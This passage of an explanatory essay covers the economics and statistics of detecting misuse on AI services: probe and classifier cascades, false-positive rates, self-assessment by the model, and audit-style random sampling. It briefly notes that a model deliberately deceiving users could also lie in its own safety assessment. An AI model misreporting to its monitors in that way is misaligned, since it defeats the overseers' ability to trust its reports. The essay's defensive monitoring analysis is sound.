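Suppose the probe on the hypothetical service clears 95 million conversations a day, flags 10,000 outright and passes the other 4.99 million to the language model. At one cent per conversation, the language model now costs about $50,000 a day instead of $1 million. Suppose also that 4 of the 100 harmful conversations score below $\tau_1$, 66 fall in the middle and 30 score above $\tau_2$. If the language model detects 90% of the harmful conversations it receives, the cascade catches $30 + 0.9 \times 66$, or about 89. The cascade never rechecks the 4 that the probe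 cleared, so the lower threshold caps recall at 96%, however good the language model is. Lowering $\tau_1$ raises the cap but sends more harmless conversations to the expensive model.

The upper threshold is much less useful when harm is this rare. It saves the $100 it would cost to have the language model read 10,000 conversations, but only 30 of the 10,000 resulting flags are correct. A company would do better to have the model read those conversations too, unless it needs to cut off an answer immediately.

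Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons do without an upper threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that escalates every exchange above a single threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score then blends both detectors' opinions:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

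Each $z$ is a *logit*, a score that is positive when harm looks more likely than not. Blending helps because the two detectors make different mistakes. On attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. The researchers measured this only on attacks, so the detectors' mistakes on harmless look-alikes could overlap more.

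If a cascade's cheap detector costs $c_1$ per conversation, its expensive one costs $c_2$, and it escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost per conversation is $c_1 + e\,c_2$. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, the cheap detector was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1$, or 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything, and the cheap detector accounted for 77% of that total. The probe that replaced it costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 5.5%. This is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost, matching the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Because the probe costs so little, any further savings would have to come almost entirely from escalating less traffic.

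### Probes and their costs

A probe scores text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $x_j$ at token $j$ by learned weights $w$ and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only this small sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version over the same text needs about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues point out that a prompted classifier as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of serving that model.

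Simple averages of token scores work badly on long inputs. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score +5, and every harmless token scores −1. In a 100-token message containing this passage, the average is +2. In a 10,000-token document containing it, the average is −0.97, almost the same as the −1 for a document with nothing harmful in it.

Attention probes try to solve this by learning which tokens deserve weight. In the simplest form,

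$$f(S)=\sum_{j} a_j\,v^\top y_j, \qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q^\top y_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q^\top y_k)}$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation vector after a small neural network has transformed it, $q$ determines how much a token counts and $v$ determines how harmful it looks. When Kramár and colleagues trained such probes on short prompts, the probes flagged too many harmless long ones. The researchers therefore designed MultiMax, a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average. But the longer a text is, the more likely it is to contain an odd token that scores highly. The probe they finally selected computes weighted averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the largest. Training on long inputs was an alternative, but it raised the cost of training more than tenfold. They concluded that a probe needs varied training data as well as a better design to perform well across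 different kinds of input.

Google now runs probes of this kind on Gemini. In DeepMind's tests, the selected probe did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent 8% of inputs to Flash had a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. With other thresholds, the cascade still outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies that only about 2% of inputs went to Flash. These methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

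On the hypothetical service, 8% would be 8 million conversations a day, which would cost $80,000 at a cent each. The true share might well be smaller, because the test data included many attacks and look-alikes and so had more doubtful cases than ordinary traffic.

The main alternative to a probe is a small language model trained to classify text. Cunningham and colleagues compared the two on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get weapons information. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 and beat a classifier about a third that size. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a drawback on a service that many chemistry students use.

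A probe that needs little computation can still slow a service down. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Reflection AI's Beam model. The paper's Iris Cyber Probe has only about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so earlier messages influence the scores of later ones. With 64 people using the system at once and the probe sharing the model's processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a dedicated processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the test system then needed five processors instead of four. A company with thousands of processors could presumably share the extra ones more efficiently.

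### Flag rates on live traffic

The most direct way to learn how often a detector flags ordinary conversations is to run it on them. Anthropic did this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, which means that the new cascade scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues set this against 0.38% for the first version of the classifiers, which Anthropic described in 2025, but they also give figures for three more recent designs:

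| Design | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade starting with a small classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% therefore came before Anthropic added the probe. The probe raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%, but cut compute eightfold. The paper's 40-fold saving is also relative to the table row with the highest compute use. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold, which is still large.

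The 0.05% figure counts all refusals, right or wrong, so it isn't based on a reference standard. It is still effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false flags can't outnumber all flags, and it is close to that rate when harm is very rare. But it covers only one group of weapons. A service that ran similar detectors for fraud, hacking and child abuse would have to add their false flags to the total.

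The 0.05% is a share of queries, so the number of conversations affected depends on how the flags are distributed. The hypothetical service handles 500 million exchanges a day and would flag 250,000 of them. Those flags would affect about 50,000 conversations if they filled whole conversations, and nearly 250,000 if they were scattered.

Live traffic also differs from public collections of real conversations. Anthropic set the single classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of conversations between real people and ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same classifier refused 0.038%, so the WildChat rate was about 2.6 times too high.

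The shadow deployment does not measure recall, so Anthropic had testers spend an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to get dangerous answers. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful detail on more than five of eight questions. The testers found one, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. The lower rate is encouraging but could be due to chance. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about one time in nine. The rate per attempt also cannot be converted into the share of real misuse that the cascade catches.

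### Choosing harmless test data

Most published false-positive rates come from test sets, which developers often fill with hard cases on purpose. Hard cases are good for comparing detectors, because a detector that can tell an attacker from a defender is more useful than one that can only tell an attacker from someone asking about cooking. But they are a poor basis for predicting how many flags a service will produce.

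Reflection AI's results show how large the difference can be. Alfano and colleagues set the Iris probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless *traces* (records of whole sessions with an AI agent) in a set full of cybersecurity work. They then kept that threshold and measured how often the probe flagged several kinds of harmless data. The right-hand column applies each rate to the hypothetical service, assuming all its conversations resembled that data.

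| Harmless data | Share flagged | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Traces from Gray Swan, a security-testing firm | 19.3% | 19 million |
| Traces from Handshake, a data supplier | 9.6% | 10 million |
| Deployment traces | 6.9% | 7 million |
| Synthetic traces from automated attack tests | 2.5% | 2.5 million |
| Coding sessions by real users (SWE-chat) | 0.56% | 560,000 |

The false-positive rate varies about 34-fold with the same detector and threshold. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, but the rate still varies more than tenfold without it. The deployment figure also doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Of the 3,277 deployment traces, 1,459 (45%) contained harm, so they were clearly selected for their closeness to cyber misuse.

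Even the coding sessions are harder than average for a detector. Some ran to a million tokens, which gives it many chances to make a mistake, and code looks more like hacking than an everyday request such as a cover letter does. The probe's false-positive rate could be even lower on everyday chat, but only a test could confirm that.

A simple formula connects the hard and easy cases. If a share $h$ of harmless traffic is hard, the overall false-positive rate is

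$$f = h\,f_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\,f_{\text{easy}}$$

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of hard cases and 0.001% of easy ones, and 0.5% of the hypothetical service's traffic is hard. The overall false-flag rate is 0.026%, or 26,000 false flags a day. Applying the 5% rate to all traffic would give an estimate of 5 million, while testing only on easy cases would give 1,000. If 5% of traffic were hard instead, there would be about 251,000 false flags, so the company can't predict its workload until it has estimated $h$, the hard share of its own traffic.

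In the same calculation, when 0.5% of traffic is hard, that traffic accounts for 25,000 of the 26,000 false flags, or 96%. A low overall rate can therefore hide a false-flag rate of one in twenty for security engineers and toxicologists. The company needs the overall rate to plan its reviews and the rate on hard cases to know whether it is treating those people badly.

DeepMind chose its harmless test data well, with separate sets for non-cyber prompts, deliberately difficult short prompts, difficult conversations with several turns, and long inputs drawn at random from traffic. But its main comparison combined false positives and missed attacks into one weighted error, with the most weight on false positives for non-cyber prompts. This score can rank detectors by their designers' priorities, but it can't be used to calculate how many flags a detector would raise each day.

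A false-positive rate should also be reported with the recall at the same threshold and in the same unit. Reflection AI's best-known figure is that the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks (single requests or actions within a trace) at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on whole traces. At that threshold, Iris flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks. Counted by trace, it caught 94.1% of harmful traces and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones.

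How Iris compares with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier, also depends on whether chunks or whole traces are counted. Kimi K3 caught only 72.7% of harmful chunks but 92.6% of harmful traces, almost as many as Iris. The Iris probe is much better at finding where in a session the harm occurs, which matters for interrupting an agent mid-attack. For choosing which sessions a person should read, the two have nearly equal recall, and Kimi K3 flagged only one of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions at its 5% setting, compared with 18 for Iris. The comparison is not exact, because Kimi K3 judged sessions whole, or in large parts if they were very long. These results are a good argument for a cascade in which the probe reads everything and a general model checks what the probe flags.

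A stricter threshold would suit the hypothetical service better than the 5% setting. At Reflection AI's 1% setting, Iris caught 80.2% of harmful traces and flagged 0.09% of coding sessions. If those rates held, the service would get about 90,000 false flags a day, and about one flag in 1,100 would be true, compared with one in 6,000 at the 5% setting. But the 0.09% figure comes from only three flagged sessions out of 3,217, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.27%, or 30,000 to 270,000 false flags a day.

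### Reference standards made by other models

People seldom label the prompts in these evaluations by hand, because nobody can afford to pay experts to read millions of tokens. DeepMind labels each prompt by the dataset it comes from, so a prompt from an attack set counts as harmful. This works if the datasets' builders sorted the prompts carefully, but it measures performance on typical attacks and typical harmless prompts that resemble them, not on the borderline requests that reviewers disagree about.

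Reflection AI used a language model as the judge, which answered a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy for each chunk and explored both branches when it was unsure. If the branches led to different verdicts, the chunk got no label and did not count in the results. That keeps bad labels out of the training data, but it also removes some of the most ambiguous cases from the test, so the probe could perform worse on them than the published figures suggest.

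The judge's own mistakes have the opposite effect, probably making the probe's measured false-positive rate on chunks higher than the true rate. In harmful traces, Iris flagged 21% of the chunks that the judge had labelled harmless, compared with only 0.8% of chunks in traces with no harm. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks in harmful traces, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. The same judge also labelled the training data, so the test partly measures how well the probe has learned that judge's labelling patterns.

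A test on outside data partly avoids this problem. On 1,000 harmful requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, Iris caught 78.7% at the 5% setting and flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. These were short, isolated prompts, unlike the long sessions it had trained on, and the general-purpose language models did better at low false-positive rates. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. With Iris, 0.56% of all attack attempts succeeded without being flagged, down from 8.27%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt.

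### Letting a model assess its own conversations

Anthropic also lowers the cost of a capable judge by having the model that answered the user assess the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the conversation.

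The method adds little compute because it reuses the *KV cache*, the stored results of the model's earlier computation on the conversation. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation, whereas Claude only has to read the new instruction and write a few tokens. The added compute is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. That is far more compute than a probe uses but far less than a second large model would use.

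At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of those that most urgently needed review. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may itself miss some misuse. If, for example, that classifier finds 80% of all serious misuse and self-assessment catches 94% of those cases, self-assessment's true recall is between 75% and 95%, depending on how many of the remaining cases it catches.

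The lower end seems more likely, because Claude learned from a stronger model how to assess conversations. According to 凤凰网, Claude was first trained to imitate example assessments written by Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded for, among other things, giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview can't recognise some kind of harm, Claude probably can't either, and a test against a similar model won't reveal the gap.

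A 1% false-positive rate on the hypothetical service would mean a million false flags a day, and only about one flag in 10,000 would be true. Some of the million might be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. That is too many to review one at a time, so each night Anthropic's system groups the flags by customer organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. The priority score and the grouping therefore do much of the filtering, and the 1% figure alone would make the method look worse than it is.

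The best argument for self-assessment is its results in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams.

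Self-assessment also improves as models do. In a test of four model sizes at a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Self-assessment can also recognise some harms outside its training. When the researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data, recall on fraud stayed above 80%, which a probe trained on a fixed list of harms would be unlikely to achieve. The blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues more generally that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful models should be better at it.

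The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the judge is the same model that just answered the request. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier may understand less, but whatever persuaded the main model to help has not persuaded the classifier. Self-assessment only works if the model can step back from that persuasion when it is instructed to assess the conversation. There is some reason to think it can, because the same blog post finds that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may help with a request that it would call harmful if asked. That inconsistency is bad in an assistant, but it means self-assessment may catch harmful requests that the model has helped with.

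Self-assessment is a poor defence against a model that deliberately deceives its users, because the model could also lie in its assessment. For ordinary human misuse, confident mistakes are probably the bigger worry. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it mostly tracked how consistently they would give the same answer, so a model that was consistently wrong could still be confident. Judging whether a request is harmful is a different task, and the fraud result suggests that self-assessment generalises better than it did in this study. But the study is a good reason not to assume that training a model to judge itself will expose all its errors.

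Self-assessment performed poorly when Anthropic tested it for blocking attacks in real time, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who are blocked know immediately that they were detected, and they can try again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment only in the background, where users don't learn that they were flagged, and still needs detectors such as the weapons cascade for blocking.

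O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and independent controls, which seems right given that self-assessment costs so little. Anthropic could test the independence objection directly, since each assessment records whether Claude refused. The objection concerns conversations in which Claude helped, and an average can hide how well self-assessment does on those. Suppose Claude had refused in 80% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and self-assessment caught 90% of those refusals. An overall figure of 78% would then mean that it caught only 30% of the conversations in which Claude helped.

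## What a random sample can and cannot prove

Companies mostly measure a detector's recall against another detector's results or against attacks that their own testers wrote. Neither method can reveal a kind of harm that both detectors miss and no tester thought of. To find such harm, a company has to draw conversations at random from the unflagged traffic and have people read them. This is the only way to measure misses that doesn't depend on the detectors, because the draw ignores their results. Auditors have worked out how much such a sample proves when readers find no harm in it.

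### Testing a control

Auditors call a rule meant to prevent accounting errors, such as requiring a manager to approve every payment, an internal control. To test this one, an auditor draws payments at random and counts the *deviations*, which are the payments made without approval. This is called *attribute sampling* because each item either has the attribute or lacks it, and the auditor measures only the rate. A detector is also a control, and each harmful conversation it lets through is a deviation.

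Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of deviations at which they would still rely on the control. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets for auditors of listed companies, gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5%. If a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is above 5%. With two or more deviations, the risk may be too high. If 5% of payments lacked approval, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations only 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer 42% of the time.

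Auditors use *discovery sampling* when they expect no deviations at all. They take the smallest sample that can support the conclusion that the deviation rate is below the tolerable rate (59 items for a tolerable rate of 5%), and a single deviation fails the test. Allowing one deviation raises the sample to 93 items. Discovery sampling suits serious harm, because a company that finds its model helping someone make a nerve agent doesn't need to estimate a rate before it acts. But a tolerable rate of 5%, which may work in accounting, is too high here, because it would mean 5 million harmful conversations a day on the hypothetical service.

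### How many conversations to read

If a share $p$ of conversations is harmful, a random conversation is harmless with probability $1-p$, and $n$ random conversations are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance $C$ of drawing at least one harmful conversation is therefore

$$C = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The US food-safety agency uses this formula to plan its own checks, in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). Solving it for $n$ gives the sample size:

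$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

An inspector needs 299 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation when 1% of items have one. For harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the inspector needs 2,995,731 samples, or about 3 million. As a check, 3 million is 3% of the hypothetical service's daily traffic, so each of the 100 harmful conversations has a 97% chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all 100 is $0.97^{100}$, a little under 5%. Reading 3 million conversations at five minutes each would take about 31,000 eight-hour shifts. At $5 each, they would cost $15 million to read.

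That calculation is for all traffic, and harm is even rarer in unflagged traffic. The example detector with 90% recall leaves 10 harmful conversations among 99.9 million, so a reviewer would need about 30 million random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one. Missed conversations become harder to find this way as the detector improves, and at 99% recall the reviewer would need about 300 million checks.

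A small service has to check almost as many conversations as a large one. In an example from *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit statistics, an auditor who wants to rule out a 3% error rate among only 1,000 items has to check 94 of them. With an unlimited number of items, the auditor would have to check 99. A service with 100,000 conversations a day and the same prevalence would also need to check about 3 million conversations, which is all of its traffic for a month.

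### The rule of three

A realistic sample will nearly always find nothing, and the company then needs to know how high the rate of harm could still be. The usual margin of error is useless here. It depends on how much the items in the sample vary, and a sample with no harmful conversations doesn't vary, so the margin comes out as zero. A better method is to ask which rate would make a clean sample surprising. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small gives

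$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. Auditors' printed tables agree with it. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, the upper limit for 300 items is 1.0% with no deviations and 1.6% with one.

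Suppose a team on the hypothetical service reads 10,000 random unflagged conversations and finds no harm. The rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which is about 30,000 harmful conversations a day. The detector finds 90 a day, so its recall could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%. The table shows what larger samples would establish if they also contained no harm.

| Clean checks | Upper limit on misses a day | Lowest recall still plausible | Chance of a clean sample if the detector really misses 10 a day |
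|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% | 99% |
| 1 million | 300 | 23% | 90% |
| 10 million | 30 | 75% | 37% |
| 30 million | 10 | 90% | 5% |

A company that advertises 90% recall because its reviewers found nothing in 10,000 conversations has almost no evidence for the claim. A review that found no missed cases in 30 million unflagged conversations could prove it, but even a detector with 90% recall would probably fail that test, because a sample that size would contain about three of its misses.

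The upper limit is also a bad estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the probability of events that haven't happened yet, warns that using such limits in decisions can backfire. For example, a company might review conversations whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost. If stopping a harmful conversation averts a loss of $500,000, using the upper limit of 0.03% as the chance of harm gives an expected saving of $150 per conversation, so paying people $5 per conversation to read all 100 million would seem worthwhile. At the true rate among unflagged conversations, the expected saving is about five cents each. Drug safety has a similar problem. Regulators want companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*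 notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

The paper on priors recommends combining the sample with everything already known about the rate. That is good advice for surgeons, who have other hospitals' records. But much of what an AI company knows about harm on its service came from its detectors, so a prior built from their flags would make the estimate depend on the detectors again, which random sampling was supposed to prevent.

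### Errors that a larger sample doesn't fix

Auditors distinguish two reasons a conclusion drawn from a sample can be wrong. *Sampling risk* is the chance that the items drawn are unlike the rest, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Non-sampling risk* covers everything else, such as using the wrong test or failing to recognise an error in a document, and it remains even if the auditor examines every item. The PCAOB considers that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible, which may be true when the tolerable rate is 5% but is hard to believe when it is one in a million. If reviewers overlook one harmful conversation in five, the upper limit rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$, and reading more conversations won't reveal the ones they miss.

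The list from which a sample is drawn can also be incomplete. Writing to customers to confirm the debts in a company's books, for example, can't reveal debts that the company never recorded. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, therefore requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection. In AI monitoring, a sample drawn from the detectors' logs would have missed all 133 million exchanges on which Anthropic's biology classifiers failed to run.

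Under the same standard, an item that the auditor can't examine, for example because someone lost the paperwork, counts as a deviation unless another procedure can settle the matter. This rule would rarely be practical for an AI company. If 5 conversations in a sample of 10,000 belonged to customers whose contracts forbid the company from reading them, the measured rate of harm would be at least 0.05%, or 50,000 conversations a day. The company can reasonably leave such customers out of the population, but then its conclusion doesn't apply to them, and it should report how much traffic it left out.

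### Choosing items by value

Accounting errors matter in proportion to the money involved, but simple random sampling gives every invoice the same chance of being picked. In the late 1950s Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began working on this problem and on that of clean samples, in which the auditor finds no errors. He and Frederick Stephan of Princeton developed a solution, which Stringer presented in 1963. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes it as apparently the first use of *monetary-unit sampling*, in which the auditor samples individual dollars instead of invoices. The auditor imagines all the dollars in an account laid end to end, picks dollars at fixed intervals, and examines the invoice each one belongs to. An $800 invoice is then eight times as likely to be picked as a $100 one, and any invoice larger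 than the interval is certain to be picked.

The National Academies' example has five items worth $2,000 in total:

| Recorded value | Error | Share of the value that is wrong | Chance that one random dollar selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30 | 10% | 15% |
| $800 | $40 | 5% | 40% |
| $600 | $60 | 10% | 30% |
| $200 | $50 | 25% | 10% |
| $100 | $100 | 100% | 5% |

Auditors record the share that is wrong, called the *tainting*. The average tainting, weighted by the chances in the last column, is 14%, and 14% of $2,000 is $280, the total error. The method is therefore right on average. But each draw has only a 5% chance of picking the smallest item, which is entirely wrong and contains more than a third of the error.

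On an AI service, "value" could mean the severity of the harm a conversation might lead to, or the number of people it could reach. The company would have to estimate this before anyone reads the conversation, perhaps from its topic, the model's capability and whether the output goes to one user or to a business customer's million readers. Suppose 100,000 of the hypothetical service's daily unflagged conversations concern laboratory work on pathogens, and the company gives each of these 1,000 points and every other conversation one point. The pathogen conversations then hold half the points, so they would make up about 5,000 of 10,000 draws, compared with about 10 in an equal-chance sample. If none of the 5,000 is harmful, the rule of three puts the upper limit on harmful conversations in this group at about 60 a day. The limit for the rest of the traffic would be about twice as high as in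 an equal-chance sample, because only half the draws come from it.

Severity is a much less reliable guide for sampling than dollar value. Stringer's method assumes that errors are overstatements and that none exceeds the item's recorded value. This makes sense for invoices, because nobody can overstate a $100 invoice by more than $100. But a conversation with a severity score of one could be the worst of the year. Sampling in proportion to severity would also never select a conversation that scores zero, so every conversation needs a minimum score above zero.

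The PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. Its example is an item whose error could by itself exceed the tolerable amount. A conversation that gives someone help with a pandemic pathogen surely fits that description. By this standard, a company can't rely on sampling to catch this harm and has to run some detector on every conversation.

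### Relying on detectors as auditors rely on controls

Auditors keep their samples small partly by relying on the client's own controls. They often reason with a formula called the audit risk model:

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

Audit risk is the chance that a serious error exists and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise without controls, control risk is the chance that the controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The PCAOB splits detection risk into the risk that broad checks miss the error (such as comparing this year's totals with last year's) and the risk that the sample misses it. In one of its examples, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100%. The auditor expects the controls to miss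 50% of serious errors and the broad checks to miss 30%. The sample may then have a $0.05/(1 \times 0.5 \times 0.3)$, or 33%, chance of missing the error. In a test for a 5% error rate, accepting a 33% chance of a miss instead of 5% would cut a discovery sample from 59 items to 22.

An AI company could treat its detectors as the controls, but, like an auditor, it would first need evidence that they work. Suppose the hypothetical service's screening cascade misses 10% of harmful conversations and a second detector that runs overnight misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives a 2% chance that a harmful conversation gets past both, which is already below 5%. According to PCAOB's table, the sample may not be necessary for combinations like that. The company would conclude that it could stop reading random conversations.

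But multiplying assumes that the two detectors' misses are unrelated, and misses can overlap just as false flags can. If the second detector misses 80% of the harmful conversations that the first missed, 8% of harmful conversations escape both, four times as many as the company thinks. If all we know is that the detectors miss 10% and 20% individually, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

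PCAOB's definitions avoid this mistake. They define the broad checks' risk as the chance of missing errors that the controls have already missed, and the sample's risk as the chance of missing errors that both have missed. Multiplying these figures is correct however closely the failures are related. But the same appendix calls them "independent risks", which could lead people to use a figure measured on all errors. For an AI company, the correct figure is the second detector's miss rate on harmful conversations that the first one missed. Measuring it on real traffic requires a collection of such conversations, which random reading finds slowly. Testers can write artificial ones, but these will include only the kinds of miss that somebody has thought of.

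### Concealment

The calculations so far mostly assume that a reviewer who opens a harmful conversation will recognise it. Auditors can usually make the equivalent assumption about honest mistakes but not about fraud. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, describes employees forging signatures, managers altering shipping documents and outsiders sending false confirmations. Auditors rarely authenticate such documents and aren't trained to. The standard warns that procedures that are good at finding errors may be ineffective against fraud. The revised international fraud standard, published in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2026. It states that even a properly conducted audit will miss some fraud, but that this doesn't justify settling for weak evidence.

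Records of how fraud is discovered also suggest that routine checks find a minority of it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) studied 2,402 cases of fraud by employees and managers. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them, and a typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered (Folsom Local News, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag*, 2026). Tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method (CFO Brew, *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*). The study includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many tips and audits both miss.

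People who seriously misuse AI have reason to hide it, for instance by spreading an operation over many accounts. Concealment doesn't change the chance that a random sample includes one of their conversations, but the reviewer may judge that conversation harmless. If reviewers recognise only one in four concealed cases, a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million harm takes about 12 million checks instead of 3 million. Reviewing conversations one at a time can't detect an operation in which no single conversation looks harmful, however many are checked.

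It helps reviewers to read all of an account's conversations together. If 10 in a million accounts are harmful each month, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300,000 accounts has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful account. But at 50 conversations per account, reviewers would have to read 15 million conversations.

Auditors respond to concealment by adding checks that aren't random. They visit warehouses unannounced and pick out accounting entries with suspicious features, such as round numbers, little explanation, a seldom-used account or an author who doesn't normally make entries. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* explains that they must also make some of their procedures unpredictable. Random sampling of AI conversations is good for this, since someone who knows exactly what the detectors flag still can't influence which conversations it selects.

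Random checks are also good at finding common harms that every detector misses. A team that reads 10,000 unflagged conversations a day has a 95% chance of finding, within a month, any harm that affects at least 1,000 conversations a day, if it recognises the harm when it reads it. The business customer behind more than 100,000 child-abuse violations on Anthropic's service is an example of misuse on that scale. If that many violating conversations went unflagged on the hypothetical service in one month, the team would read about ten of them.

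A random sample of all traffic, flagged and unflagged, can also measure fairly common things, such as the share of harmless traffic that is hard for a detector to judge. If that share is 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 such conversations, enough to place the true figure between roughly 0.36% and 0.64%.

When a random check finds a miss, the auditing rules are a good guide to what to do next. FRC requires the auditor to investigate the cause, and allows them to dismiss a deviation as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances and with a high degree of certainty. If several deviations share a feature, the auditor may examine every item that has it. Suppose the hypothetical service's reviewers find two missed cases of fraud, both in a language the detector handles poorly. The service could run a better model on every conversation in that language, at one cent each. This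 would find misses that would otherwise turn up in the random sample about once every three years.

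## Risk-weighted sampling to measure how much harm is missed

A random sample gives an honest picture of what the detectors missed, but nearly every label (a judgement that a conversation is or isn't harmful) goes to a conversation that nobody had any reason to suspect. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how expensive this is. If a detector's recall is $r$ and prevalence is $\pi$, estimating the recall from a random sample with a standard error of $w$ takes about

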